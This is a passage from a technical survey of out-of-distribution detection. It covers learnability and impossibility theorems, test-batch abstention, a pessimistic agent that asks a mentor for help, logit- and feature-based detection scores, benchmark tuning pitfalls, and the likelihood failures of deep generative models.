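A different score might avoid the problem with ReLU networks. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any algorithm can learn to detect novel inputs. In their setup, the learner receives labeled examples from the familiar distribution only. It must produce a rule that classifies familiar inputs and rejects those from a second, unseen distribution. After training, inputs come from a mixture of the two distributions in unknown proportions.

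Detection counts as learnable if one algorithm, given enough examples, comes as close as desired to the lowest error that its class of rules allows. The same algorithm must do this for every admissible pair of a familiar and a novel distribution, so whether detection is learnable depends on which pairs are admissible.

If some inputs could come from either distribution, no rule can classify those inputs correctly every time. The learner also can't tell which rule would make the fewest errors. Suppose blurred pictures make up 20% of familiar inputs and 50% of novel ones, and familiar and novel blurred pictures are otherwise indistinguishable. If 1% of all inputs are novel, accepting blurred pictures causes errors on 0.5% of inputs and rejecting them causes errors on 19.8%, so the rule should accept them. If 90% are novel, accepting them causes errors on 45% and rejecting them on only 2%, so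 the rule should reject them. The training data look the same in both situations, so an algorithm that chooses well in one will choose badly in the other.

Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is not learnable when all pairs are allowed, except for trivial classes of rules. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved impossibility results for AUROC as well, even though AUROC doesn't depend on the proportions of familiar and novel inputs. They advise against expecting any detector to work universally.

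Detection can fail even when no input could come from both distributions. Fang and colleagues proved that, for fully connected networks, detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite, in which case a large enough network suffices. Digital images meet this condition, but that helps little in practice because a 32-by-32-pixel color picture with 256 brightness levels can take about 10^7398 forms. A learner could accept exactly the pictures in its training data and reject all others, but it would succeed only after seeing nearly every familiar picture that can occur.

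### Holes that no sample reveals

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give a simpler and stronger argument for why separation isn't enough. Suppose a detector's only input is an animal's weight. Cats can have any weight between 3 and 6 kilograms except for a gap one gram wide, and every novel animal's weight falls in that gap. The distributions don't overlap, so a perfect rule exists. But even if cats could have weights in the gap, a random sample of 100 cats with weights spread evenly across the range would have a 97% chance of including none there. The sample therefore gives almost no information about where the gap is, or whether there is one.

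The gap could be anywhere, so the novel animals may have any weight the learner accepts. To be safe, the learner would have to reject every weight, including those of nearly all cats. More examples shrink the undetectable gap but never rule it out.

Garov and Chaudhuri use this argument to derive a lower limit on the error. If a share a of all inputs is novel, then for every learning algorithm there is a pair of non-overlapping distributions on which its expected error is at least a(1 − a). With 10% novel inputs, that is 9%, compared with 10% for a system with no detector, which accepts every input. So in the worst case, even the best detector removes at most a tenth of the errors.

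The same construction disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. In ordinary classification, a class of rules is learnable if its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. Fang and colleagues conjectured that a finite VC dimension also makes detection learnable, provided the class always contains a rule that does nearly as well as possible on both familiar and novel inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample uses rules that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. This class has a VC dimension of 1, but no algorithm can learn from familiar numbers which number to leave out.

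### Conditions that make detection possible

Garov and Chaudhuri then ask which further assumptions would make detection learnable, and distinguish two senses of "learnable". In uniform learning, the required number of examples is known in advance and is the same for all admissible pairs of distributions. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm still eventually stops with the desired accuracy, but the number of examples it needs depends on the distribution it faces, so nobody can state a sufficient number in advance.

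Their results refer to the support of a distribution, which is roughly the region where its inputs can occur. All the rows below assume that the familiar and novel supports don't overlap.

| Further assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap of known minimum width between the supports | Possible | Possible if the familiar support has a known maximum size |
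| A familiar or novel density that changes no faster than a known rate | Possible | Possible if the familiar support has a known maximum size |
| A convex familiar support, in two or more dimensions | Impossible | Impossible |
| A convex familiar support and a familiar distribution with a density | Possible | Impossible, even with a known maximum size |

The positive results build on one cautious procedure. The learner considers every admissible pair of distributions, one familiar and one novel, that is consistent with its training data. It accepts an input only if none of the novel distributions in those pairs could produce it. As long as the assumptions hold, the procedure never accepts a novel input, so its only errors are rejections of familiar inputs. The mathematical question is whether these errors become rare as the training data grow.

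When the gap between familiar and novel inputs is known, a simplified version of the procedure becomes a nearest-neighbor detector. Suppose the training cats weigh 3.0, 3.4 and 5.0 kilograms, and every novel animal differs in weight from every possible cat by more than half a kilogram. The detector can then safely accept any animal within half a kilogram of a training cat, or from 2.5 to 3.9 and from 4.5 to 5.5 kilograms. It rejects a 4.2-kilogram cat until the sample includes a cat within half a kilogram of that weight.

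The maximum size matters because without it, familiar inputs could be scattered over any number of isolated spots. Suppose they occupy 2,000 of 3,000 such spots, novel inputs occupy the rest, and the learner has 1,000 examples. At least 1,000 familiar spots remain unseen, and the learner can't tell them from the 1,000 novel ones. However many examples the learner has, there could be enough spots to produce this situation. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that the worst-case error is then at least a or (1 − a)/2, whichever is smaller, where a is the share of inputs that are novel. If a is at most a third, the learner can't guarantee a lower error than it would get by accepting everything.

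A smooth density works much like a gap. If the novel density is zero at every familiar input and can't rise quickly, novel inputs must be rare close to familiar ones, so the detector can accept a small area around each training example. If instead the familiar density is smooth, it must be low near any novel input, so the detector can accept the areas where training examples are dense. This justifies density-based detectors, but only if novel inputs can't occur where familiar ones do.

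Under the convexity assumption, anything between familiar inputs is also familiar, so the detector can accept all weights from 3.0 to 5.0 kilograms, including the 4.2-kilogram cat. In two dimensions this method can fail, because nearly all familiar inputs might lie on the edge of a disc. Joining a finite number of points on a circle gives a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so the detector would reject nearly every new familiar input. If the familiar distribution has a density, it can't concentrate on an edge.

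### The conditions and real data

A gap between familiar and novel inputs is plausible when the novel inputs are far-OOD. Fang and colleagues regard handwritten digits and photographs as separated by such a gap, since they differ in both content and style. They also proved that a nearest-neighbor detector succeeds, given enough data, when there is a gap and the possible inputs are bounded, as pixel values are. They think near-OOD inputs, such as a photo of a fox shown to a cat-and-dog classifier, may overlap with familiar ones, in which case detection may not be learnable.

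Even if there is a gap between familiar and novel inputs, an engineer needs to know its minimum width to build the detector. If the true gap is narrower than assumed, the detector may accept novel inputs. Assuming a very narrow gap is safer but requires far more data to avoid rejecting familiar inputs. The training data aren't enough to determine the width, because it depends on inputs that are absent from them. The engineer could measure the distance to known kinds of novel input, but not to kinds nobody has thought of.

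The amount of data needed is another obstacle. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof covers the familiar support with small cubes and requires a sample large enough to reach all the cubes that matter. There can be up to (2R√n/t)^n cubes, where n is the number of dimensions, R the maximum size and t the width of the gap. If R is ten times t, there are up to 800 cubes in two dimensions, and about 72,000 examples are enough for an error of 10%. In ten dimensions, the formula gives about 10^18 cubes and more than 10^20 examples. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so real data may require far fewer examples, but even a 32-by-32-pixel color image has 3,072 dimensions.

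Practical detectors often measure distances between the features that a network computes, which are fewer and more meaningful than pixels. The assumption must then hold for the features, and training a network only to separate cats from dogs does not ensure that the features of airplanes lie far from those of both. Convexity is also doubtful for pixels. Blending two photographs of dogs gives a double exposure, which a detector relying on convexity would have to treat as an ordinary picture.

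These results concern the worst case, in which an opponent picks the pair of distributions after seeing the algorithm. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better on benchmarks because the data there are well behaved and nobody has chosen them to defeat a particular method, but they acknowledge that their theory still falls short of explaining this success. The impossibility theorems mean that any assurance about unseen kinds of input has to come from somewhere other than the training data, but they don't imply that a given detector will fail on a given set of pictures.

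### Looking at the test inputs before answering

A learner can also get information from the new inputs themselves, even without labels. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) give the learner a batch of these inputs before it chooses which to answer. The batch may come from any distribution, and an opponent who knows the trained classifier may have chosen it.

Both the batch and the option to abstain are necessary. Without abstention, the learner would have to guess on inputs unlike anything in training. Without the batch, an opponent could find a single input that the classifier accepts and gets wrong, and submit it thousands of times. Repeated errors can also occur without an opponent. For example, a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019 might receive many scans of COVID-19 patients that each look unremarkable but are suspicious as a group.

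Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labeled data.
2. Among all the rules that agree with it on every training example, find the one that disagrees with it on the most test inputs still accepted.
3. If they disagree on more than a chosen share e of the batch, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and answer the remaining inputs.

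In the earlier example of animals sorted by weight, the cutoff between cats and dogs could be 6, 7, 8 or 9 kilograms. Suppose the trained classifier uses 8, e is 5%, and a batch of 100 animals contains 30 that weigh 6 or 7 kilograms and one that weighs 8. A cutoff of 6 would change the answer for 30 animals, so Rejectron rejects those. A cutoff of 9 would change the answer for only one, so Rejectron stops and labels that animal a dog. It makes at most one error. El-Yaniv and Wiener's learner, which answers only when all consistent rules agree, would make no errors but would abstain on 31 animals instead of 30. The difference is larger when many rules each disagree with the classifier on a few different animals.

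This works because the true rule fits all the training data, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. If the classifier were wrong on accepted inputs that make up more than a share e of the batch, the true rule would disagree with it on all of them, and the algorithm could not have stopped. Each round removes more than a share e of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/e rounds.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with a suitable e and with high probability, the algorithm gives wrong answers on only a small share of the batch and would reject only a small share of ordinary familiar inputs. The upper limits on both shares are roughly proportional to the square root of d/n, where d is the VC dimension and n is both the number of training examples and the number of test inputs. For a linear classifier that uses nine measurements, d is 10. With 100,000 training examples and as many test inputs,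 both limits are about 6%. Halving them takes roughly four times the data, whereas ordinary classification would need only twice the data. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes of rules, no learner can avoid needing this extra data. For a large neural network, d is typically so high that the formula gives no useful limit.

The fraction of the new batch that the algorithm rejects is at most its rejection rate on familiar inputs plus the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, so it may reject everything if the two don't overlap. The limit on errors is also a fraction of the whole batch, including the rejected inputs. If the algorithm answers only 10% of the inputs, wrong answers on 6% of the batch would mean a selective risk of 60%.

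The guarantee assumes that one fixed rule from the chosen class gives the correct label for every input, old or new. In a system that labels cats and dogs, this can hold for a white dog but not for an airplane, which has no correct label. The training labels must also be essentially free of errors. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if even the best rule is wrong on 2% of inputs, no learner can guarantee that its error rate and its rejection rate on familiar inputs will both stay below 5%.

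A simplified version of Rejectron, tested on handwritten letters, trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejects the inputs that look most clearly like test inputs. One test batch mixed lowercase letters, which the system had been trained on, with capitals. Both the simplified Rejectron and SelectiveNet, which doesn't use the test batch to learn what to reject, kept errors low while rejecting mainly capitals. In another batch, half of the inputs were near-identical copies of eight letters that the classifier had gotten wrong. SelectiveNet failed on these copies, while the simplified Rejectron rejected most of them.

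A hospital that reads scans overnight could wait for a batch, and a website could review a day's images and remove some afterward, but a car has to respond to each object as it appears. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using the method as a substitute for representative data, because a face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned people might abstain far more often on people with darker skin. They recommend collecting a more diverse sample instead.

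### Asking a mentor

A system that acts over a long period can ask for help when it is unsure. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealized agent that learns from rewards and can let a mentor, such as a person, choose its next action. The agent starts with a large collection of world-models, each of which predicts what will follow from its actions, and gives each one a probability that it updates with experience. At every step it does the following:

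1. It keeps the most probable world-models until their probabilities add up to more than a chosen level, such as 99%.
2. It finds the plan with the highest expected reward under the least favorable of these models.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and computes how much reward the mentor would get. If this exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random margin, or if that value is zero, the mentor acts. Otherwise the agent carries out its plan.

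The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Suppose a warehouse robot has never driven onto the loading ramp. One of its world-models matches the real world exactly, except that in the model all rewards stop forever once the robot drives onto the ramp. Until the robot does so, no observation can favor the true model over this one. If the robot is pessimistic enough to keep this model in its set, the worst-case value of driving onto the ramp is zero, so it will do something else or ask the mentor.

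The collection contains such a model for every event that a program of limited complexity could recognize. The designers therefore don't have to foresee the harmful event or be able to describe it. The probability that the agent ever causes a given event for the first time on its own is at most

(1 − b) / w,

where b is the level in step 1 and w is the initial probability of the model in which that event ends all rewards. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% over the agent's lifetime requires a level of 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control would in effect raise w.

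The agent avoids harmless and useful new things along with dangerous ones, unless the mentor tries them first. It can still do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 1/2, and the agent learns to pick the better action more often. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of it asking for help falls toward zero.

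The theorem doesn't limit how many questions the agent asks before reaching the mentor's level, or how long that takes. Cohen and Hutter explain that finite guarantees on lost reward are impossible in fully general environments, because a single action may lead the agent into a trap it can't escape. They cite Kosoy's finite guarantee for an agent with an expert mentor, but that guarantee requires a finite set of models that includes the true one.

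Protection against a catastrophe also depends on the mentor not causing it and on the agent's world-models including the true one. Using all computable world-models would make the second assumption harmless, but no practical system could calculate with them all. Any collection small enough to use may leave out the true model, in which case the proof no longer applies.

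## Benchmark experiments with detectors built on classifiers

The impossibility theorems leave open how well a detector does on ordinary pictures. Researchers usually measure this with one standard experiment, which Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, break into four steps:

1. Train a classifier on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and then freeze it.
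2. Run it on test images from the same dataset and on images from a different one.
3. Compute a detection score for each image from the classifier's outputs or internal values.
4. Measure how well the score separates the two datasets, usually by AUROC and FPR95.

Images from a second dataset stand in for the unknown. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, these images usually show house numbers (SVHN), scenes (LSUN, iSUN and Places365) or textures. For those trained on ImageNet, they are typically nature photographs, scenes or textures.

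### Leaving room for "unknown"

In 2013, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave open-set recognition its first formal definition. They started from the fact that a linear classifier cuts the whole space of possible inputs in two, so the label "dog" extends indefinitely far beyond the dogs in the training data. A raccoon on the dog side of the boundary becomes a dog, however little it resembles one. Scheirer and colleagues used the term "open space" for the regions far from all training examples, and defined the open-space risk of a rule that recognizes one class as

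open-space risk = (size of the open space that gets the label) / (size of all the space that gets the label).

Suppose a classifier labels every animal that weighs at least 9 kilograms a dog, and the dogs in its training data weighed 9 to 39 kilograms. If animals can weigh up to 1,000 kilograms, the dog label covers a range of 991 kilograms, of which 961 lie outside the training range, so the open-space risk is 97%. Adding an upper cutoff at 49 kilograms would lower the risk to 10/40, or 25%, and the classifier would no longer label a 600-kilogram cow a dog.

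Minimizing open-space risk alone would shrink the region that receives the label to just the training examples, so the learner minimizes a weighted sum of open-space risk and training error. Scheirer and colleagues' method adds a second boundary plane to a linear classifier and gives the label only to inputs between the two planes. This removes most of the open space in the weight example, but with two or more measurements, the slab between the planes still extends indefinitely in the other directions. The definition also treats all open space as equally risky because there is no information about where unknown classes will appear.

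Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, brought the idea to deep networks. Their method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax function with one that can assign probability to "unknown":

1. For each class, average the logits of the training images that the network classifies correctly. A picture of a great white shark also produces fairly high logits for other sharks and for whales, so the average captures a whole pattern of related classes.
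2. Measure how far each of those images lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a curve from the statistics of extreme values, to the largest distances. The curve gives the probability that a new image at a certain distance is an outlier for that class.
3. For a new image, take the classes with the highest logits (ten in the experiments) and reduce each logit according to this probability.
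4. Add up the amounts removed, use the sum as the logit of an extra class, "unknown", and apply softmax to the extended list.

The earlier airplane had logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog, which gave cat a softmax probability of 95%. If the airplane is so far from the average cat that OpenMax moves three quarters of the cat logit to "unknown", the logits become 1 for cat, 1 for dog and 3 for unknown. The probability of "unknown" is then 79%, and the system rejects the picture. It also rejects a picture when the winning class has too low a probability. Ordinary calibration adjusts a classifier's confidence to match its error rate. *MetaMax* (2022), which introduces a later method that also uses Weibull curves, points out that calibration can't detect unknown classes because it assumes every input belongs to a known one.

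Bendale and Boult's test set had 50,000 ImageNet pictures from known classes, 15,000 from 360 classes missing from the training data, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which people find unrecognizable but networks classify with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than softmax with the best threshold. Its F-measure, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.595, compared with 0.407 for the two-plane method applied to the same network's logits. OpenMax seldom rejected images from classes that differed only slightly from known ones. Bendale and Boult suggest using a sample of unknown-class images to set its parameters, but acknowledge that no experiment can find the best threshold for unknown unknowns.

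### Scores from the logits

The simplest detection score is the top softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel used it to separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes and obtained an AUROC of 0.95. The AUROC was 0.85 for separating handwritten digits from printed characters with a classifier trained on the digits. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, it was 0.80 on tweets and 0.61 on blog posts, which are closer in style to newspaper text.

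Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, improved the score with a method called ODIN. It divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. With three classes and logits *a*, *b* and *c*, this gives

p(first class) = exp(a/T) / (exp(a/T) + exp(b/T) + exp(c/T)).

ODIN also shifts every pixel by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the top probability:

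new image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the log of the top probability).

The table shows how the temperature affects a classifier with the classes dog, cat and truck. The logits are invented, and the last column gives a score explained below.

| Picture | Logits (dog, cat, truck) | Top probability, T = 1 | Top probability, T = 10 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (familiar) | 8, 6, −2 | 88.1% | 45.7% | −8.13 |
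| Teapot (novel) | 5, 2, 2 | 90.9% | 40.3% | −5.09 |
| Kite (novel) | 3, 1, −7 | 88.1% | 45.7% | −3.13 |

At the usual temperature of 1, the classifier is more confident about the teapot than about the dog, because the top probability depends mainly on the gap to the second-highest logit, and a dog looks a lot like a cat. At a high temperature, it depends mainly on the average gap between the top logit and the others. That gap is 6 for the dog and 3 for the teapot, so the order reverses. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in real networks, where the lower logits tend to be spread out for familiar images, which resemble some classes and not others, and bunched together for novel ones. The pixel shift adds to the effect because it tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of novel ones.

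With T = 1,000, ODIN reduced a CIFAR-10 network's FPR95 on small ImageNet photographs to 4.3%, compared with 34.7% for the plain softmax score. It helped much less when the novel images resembled the training images. For a network trained on 80 CIFAR-100 classes and tested with the other 20 as novel images, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

No temperature can separate the dog from the kite. Each of the kite's logits is 5 lower than the dog's, which makes no difference to softmax. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, therefore proposed the energy score,

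energy = −log(exp(a) + exp(b) + exp(c)),

where low energy is a sign of a familiar input. For the dog, the sum is 2,981 + 403 + 0.1, or about 3,385, and the energy is −8.13. For the kite it is −3.13. The difference of 5 reflects the overall level of the logits, or how strongly the picture matches any of the classes at all, whereas softmax measures only how the match is divided among them.

The log of the top probability equals the energy plus the top logit, which is −8.13 + 8 = −0.13 for the dog and −3.13 + 3 = −0.13 for the kite. Familiar images tend to have lower energy but higher top logits, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 picture and a picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

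Across six novel datasets, the energy score reduced the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 network from 51% to 33%. On textures and house numbers, however, its AUROC was lower than the softmax score's. Liu and colleagues argue that low energy indicates a probable input, because training raises the logit of the correct class and the highest logit dominates the energy. This is only a tendency, because the training loss depends on the softmax probabilities alone. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits would change its energy without changing the loss.

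### Distances between features

Logits are a summary of the features, the hundreds or thousands of values in the layer before them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an input's features f(x) lie from the average features μ of the nearest class. Their score is the negative of the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance,

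score = −min over all classes of (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ),

where the matrix Σ describes how the features vary within classes. Dividing by this variation means that an unusual value counts for more in a feature that is normally stable. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 4. An input that is 3 units from the class average in the stable feature has a squared distance of (3/1)² = 9. One that is 4 units away in the variable feature has a squared distance of only (4/4)² = 1.

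Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on house numbers. The FPR95 was 67.5% with the softmax score and 45.5% with the Mahalanobis distance. It fell to 3.6% when they also shifted the pixels, much as ODIN does, and combined distances from several layers.

Their formula assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this on a trained network and found that the features did not. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version that ignores the classes and fits one Gaussian to all the data works almost as well. The score's success therefore doesn't confirm the reasoning behind it.

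Sun and colleagues make no assumption about how the features are distributed. They scale each feature vector to length 1 and use the distance to the k-th nearest training image as the score, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. This is close to applying the nearest-neighbor detector that provably works when there is a gap of known width to features instead of raw inputs. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the average FPR95 over five novel datasets was 29% with nearest neighbors and 38% with the Mahalanobis distance. Contrastive training, which pulls the features of images from the same class together, lowered the nearest-neighbor average to 11%.

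### Changing the features before scoring

Djurisic and colleagues found that deleting most of an image's features makes novel images easier to detect. Their method, activation shaping, sets all but the largest 10% or so of the features to zero. It then multiplies the remaining features by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ is the sum of the features before the deletion and s₂ is the sum after it. The network computes logits from the rescaled features, and the detector uses the energy of those logits as its score.

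With ImageNet as the familiar data and a ResNet-50 network, the average FPR95 over four novel datasets was 67% for the softmax score, 58% for plain energy and 23% for activation shaping. Deleting features without enlarging the rest gave only 50%, so most of the gain came from the enlargement. Djurisic and colleagues suggest that large networks compute far more features than they need. But an earlier method, ReAct, reached 31% by doing nearly the opposite, capping the largest features. The experiments show that both changes help on these datasets, but they are weaker evidence about why.

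*DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) changes how a network's features are computed before a detector scores them. In most image networks, each feature is an average over a grid of positions in the picture, and averaging discards information. For example, a grid of four cells with the values 1, 1, 1, 1 has the same average as one with 4, 0, 0, 0, but their maximums are 1 and 4, and their standard deviations are 0 and 1.73. *DAVIS* either replaces the average with the maximum or adds a multiple of the standard deviation to it. Any existing score can then use the new features.

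On Swin-B, a more recent type of network trained on ImageNet, nearest neighbors had an average FPR95 of 69% with the ordinary features and 37% with the DAVIS features. The best earlier method in the comparison had 50%. Hassan and colleagues chose the settings without using novel images, but their main results show the best combination of DAVIS and an existing score for each network, so the reported gain may be somewhat larger than a user would get by choosing a combination in advance.

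The same experiments show that a method's published results may not hold on a newer network. With ResNet-50, activation shaping had accepted an average of 23% of the novel images across four datasets. With Swin-B, it accepted more than 98% in each of them. Its AUROC over all five datasets in the newer test was 0.165, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Given one novel and one familiar image, it rated the novel one as more familiar about five times out of six.

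### Several networks or extra training images

Deep ensembles, a method that Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced, train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and average their probabilities:

p(cat) = (p₁(cat) + p₂(cat) + … + pₘ(cat)) / m.

The training data make the networks agree on familiar images but not on others. If three networks give an airplane a 95%, 50% and 5% probability of being a cat, the average is 50%, although two of the three were confident. For a blurred dog, all three might give 50%. The averages are the same, but the amount of disagreement distinguishes the two cases. When the three researchers trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, larger ensembles gave less confident answers. An ensemble multiplies the computation needed to train and run the model, and it offers no protection when all its members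 make the same confident mistake.

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain about images that belong to none of its classes. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* adds a term to the usual loss:

loss = −log p(correct class of a familiar image) + λ × (average of −log p(class) over all classes, for an outlier).

With two classes, the outlier term is smallest when the network splits its probability evenly, where it equals 0.69. If the network gives the outlier a 95% probability of being a cat, the term rises to 1.52. The weight λ was 0.5 in the image experiments. The outliers for the CIFAR networks came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of images from the web.

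After this training, the AUROC of the softmax score rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100. The test outliers came from other datasets, and the settings were the same for all of them. A classifier of house numbers exposed to natural photographs also became better at detecting emojis and street-view letters, which differ from the training outliers. But when the extra images were distorted with noise, the network memorized the noise pattern and detected new kinds of image no better than before. The success with real photographs is harder to interpret as protection against the unforeseen, since a collection of 80 million web images probably includes many of the things in the test sets.

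Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, object to the even split as a target because it treats a school bus as equally unlike a cat and a truck. Their method instead uses the network's prediction for the outlier as the target, softened by a temperature learned during training. They report that this lowers FPR95 by between 0.64% and 9.11% compared with ordinary outlier exposure, depending on the datasets.

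### The experimenter's choice of novel images

Some early results benefited from advance knowledge of the test. Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each novel dataset and used them to choose ODIN's temperature and pixel shift for that dataset. *Generalized ODIN* (2020), which modifies the method to avoid this tuning, points out that the original needs a separate pixel shift for every novel dataset in the benchmark. Liang and colleagues report that it hardly matters which novel images they tune on, but a system facing unforeseen inputs has no novel images to use.

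Lee and colleagues measured how much ODIN and their own method depend on being tuned with images from the novel dataset. They tuned each method once with those images and once with familiar images that they had altered to mislead the network. The table gives the FPR95 for a CIFAR-100 network tested on house numbers.

| Detector | Tuned with novel images | Tuned without them |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score (needs no tuning) | 79.7% | 79.7% |
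| ODIN | 37.3% | 87.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 8.1% | 58.1% |

ODIN became worse than the score it was meant to improve. This was one of the largest drops, and the Mahalanobis distance lost little or no performance on several other pairs of datasets. But a user can't tell beforehand how much a detector's performance will drop on unforeseen inputs.

Later methods mostly avoid such tuning, but the reported figure still depends on the choice of test images. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the same Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of 6% on iSUN, 9% on house numbers, 23% on textures, 68% on LSUN and 84% on Places365. The average over all five is 38%, but a researcher who tested only on iSUN, house numbers and textures would have reported 13%.

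Ten thousand pictures of house numbers give a precise estimate of how often a detector misses house numbers, but they amount to a single observation of how it handles novelty in general. Scheirer and colleagues quote a remark by Zhou and Huang that "each negative example is negative in its own way." Because nobody can sample novelty at random, statistics can't extend the result from five or six datasets to the next one.

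Researchers also reuse the same datasets for years. Djurisic and colleagues used the same ImageNet setup as ReAct, which makes the two methods directly comparable. But when each new method has to beat the last one on the same novel images to attract attention, the field gradually designs for those images, even if no single team tunes on them. A benchmark can still reveal failure, and the 84% on Places365 is enough to show that the Mahalanobis distance does not flag novel images reliably. A low figure on every dataset, however, would show only that the detector works for the kinds of novelty someone had already thought to include.

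## Experiments with detectors that model the inputs alone

Unlike detectors built on classifiers, anomaly detectors need no labels. They draw a boundary around the training data, check how well a network can reproduce an input, or estimate how probable the input is. The theoretical case is clearest for estimating probability, but this method fails on some ordinary pictures, and researchers have proposed several competing explanations.

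### Boundaries and reconstructions

A one-class detector learns a boundary that encloses most of the training data and flags whatever falls outside. One such method, support vector data description, finds the smallest ball that contains nearly all the training inputs and scores each input by its distance from the center. Deep versions train a network to map familiar inputs to features inside a small ball. The designer has to keep the network from mapping every input to the same point, which would make the ball tiny and the detector useless.

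These methods estimate the region where familiar inputs can occur, but not how common they are within it. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) point out in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a detector needs only the boundary of this region if novel inputs never fall inside it. But the learnability theorems show that a finite sample may not reveal where the boundary lies.

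An autoencoder is a network that compresses each input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. If trained only on familiar inputs, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as a detection score. Suppose the inputs are an animal's weight and length, the code is a single number, and the training cats all measure about 10 centimeters per kilogram. The network learns this pattern and rebuilds a 5-kilogram, 50-centimeter cat almost perfectly. A 5-kilogram animal that is 90 centimeters long breaks the pattern and gets a large error. But a 6-meter python that weighs 60 kilograms fits the pattern, so the network may rebuild it as well as it rebuilds the cat.

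Something similar happens with pictures. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), which adds a probability model to the code, on the photographs of CIFAR-10. The VAE also rebuilt pictures of house numbers surprisingly well, although its training data contained none.

### The case for likelihood

In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed estimating the density of the training inputs and refusing to predict wherever it is low. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) restates his reason, which is that a classifier has probably seen too few examples in such a region to make a reliable decision. The density that a model assigns to an input is called the input's likelihood. Since a density must add up to 1 over all possible inputs, no model can assign a high likelihood to everything.

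Nalisnick and colleagues tested the idea with three kinds of generative model. PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. A VAE gives a lower bound on the likelihood. Glow, a normalizing flow, uses a reversible function f to turn a picture x into a list of numbers that should follow a Gaussian distribution with density g. Its likelihood is

log p(x) = log g(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|,

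where the last term measures how much f stretches the space around the picture.

Researchers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the picture. This is roughly the number of bits per value that a compression program based on the model would need, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues obtained these averages with Glow:

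| Pictures | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| New pictures from the same source | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Novel pictures (house numbers; handwritten digits) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| A single uniform shade | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The model trained on animals and vehicles gave a higher likelihood to house numbers than to new animals and vehicles. The gap was 1.075 bits per dimension. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions, so this amounts to about 3,300 bits, or a likelihood about 2^3,300 times as high. The whole distribution of likelihoods was higher, so the gap wasn't caused by a few odd pictures. PixelCNN and the VAE failed on the same two pairs of datasets. Glow also gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to celebrity faces after training on the faces, and to house numbers, CIFAR-10 and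 CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet after training on ImageNet. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference.

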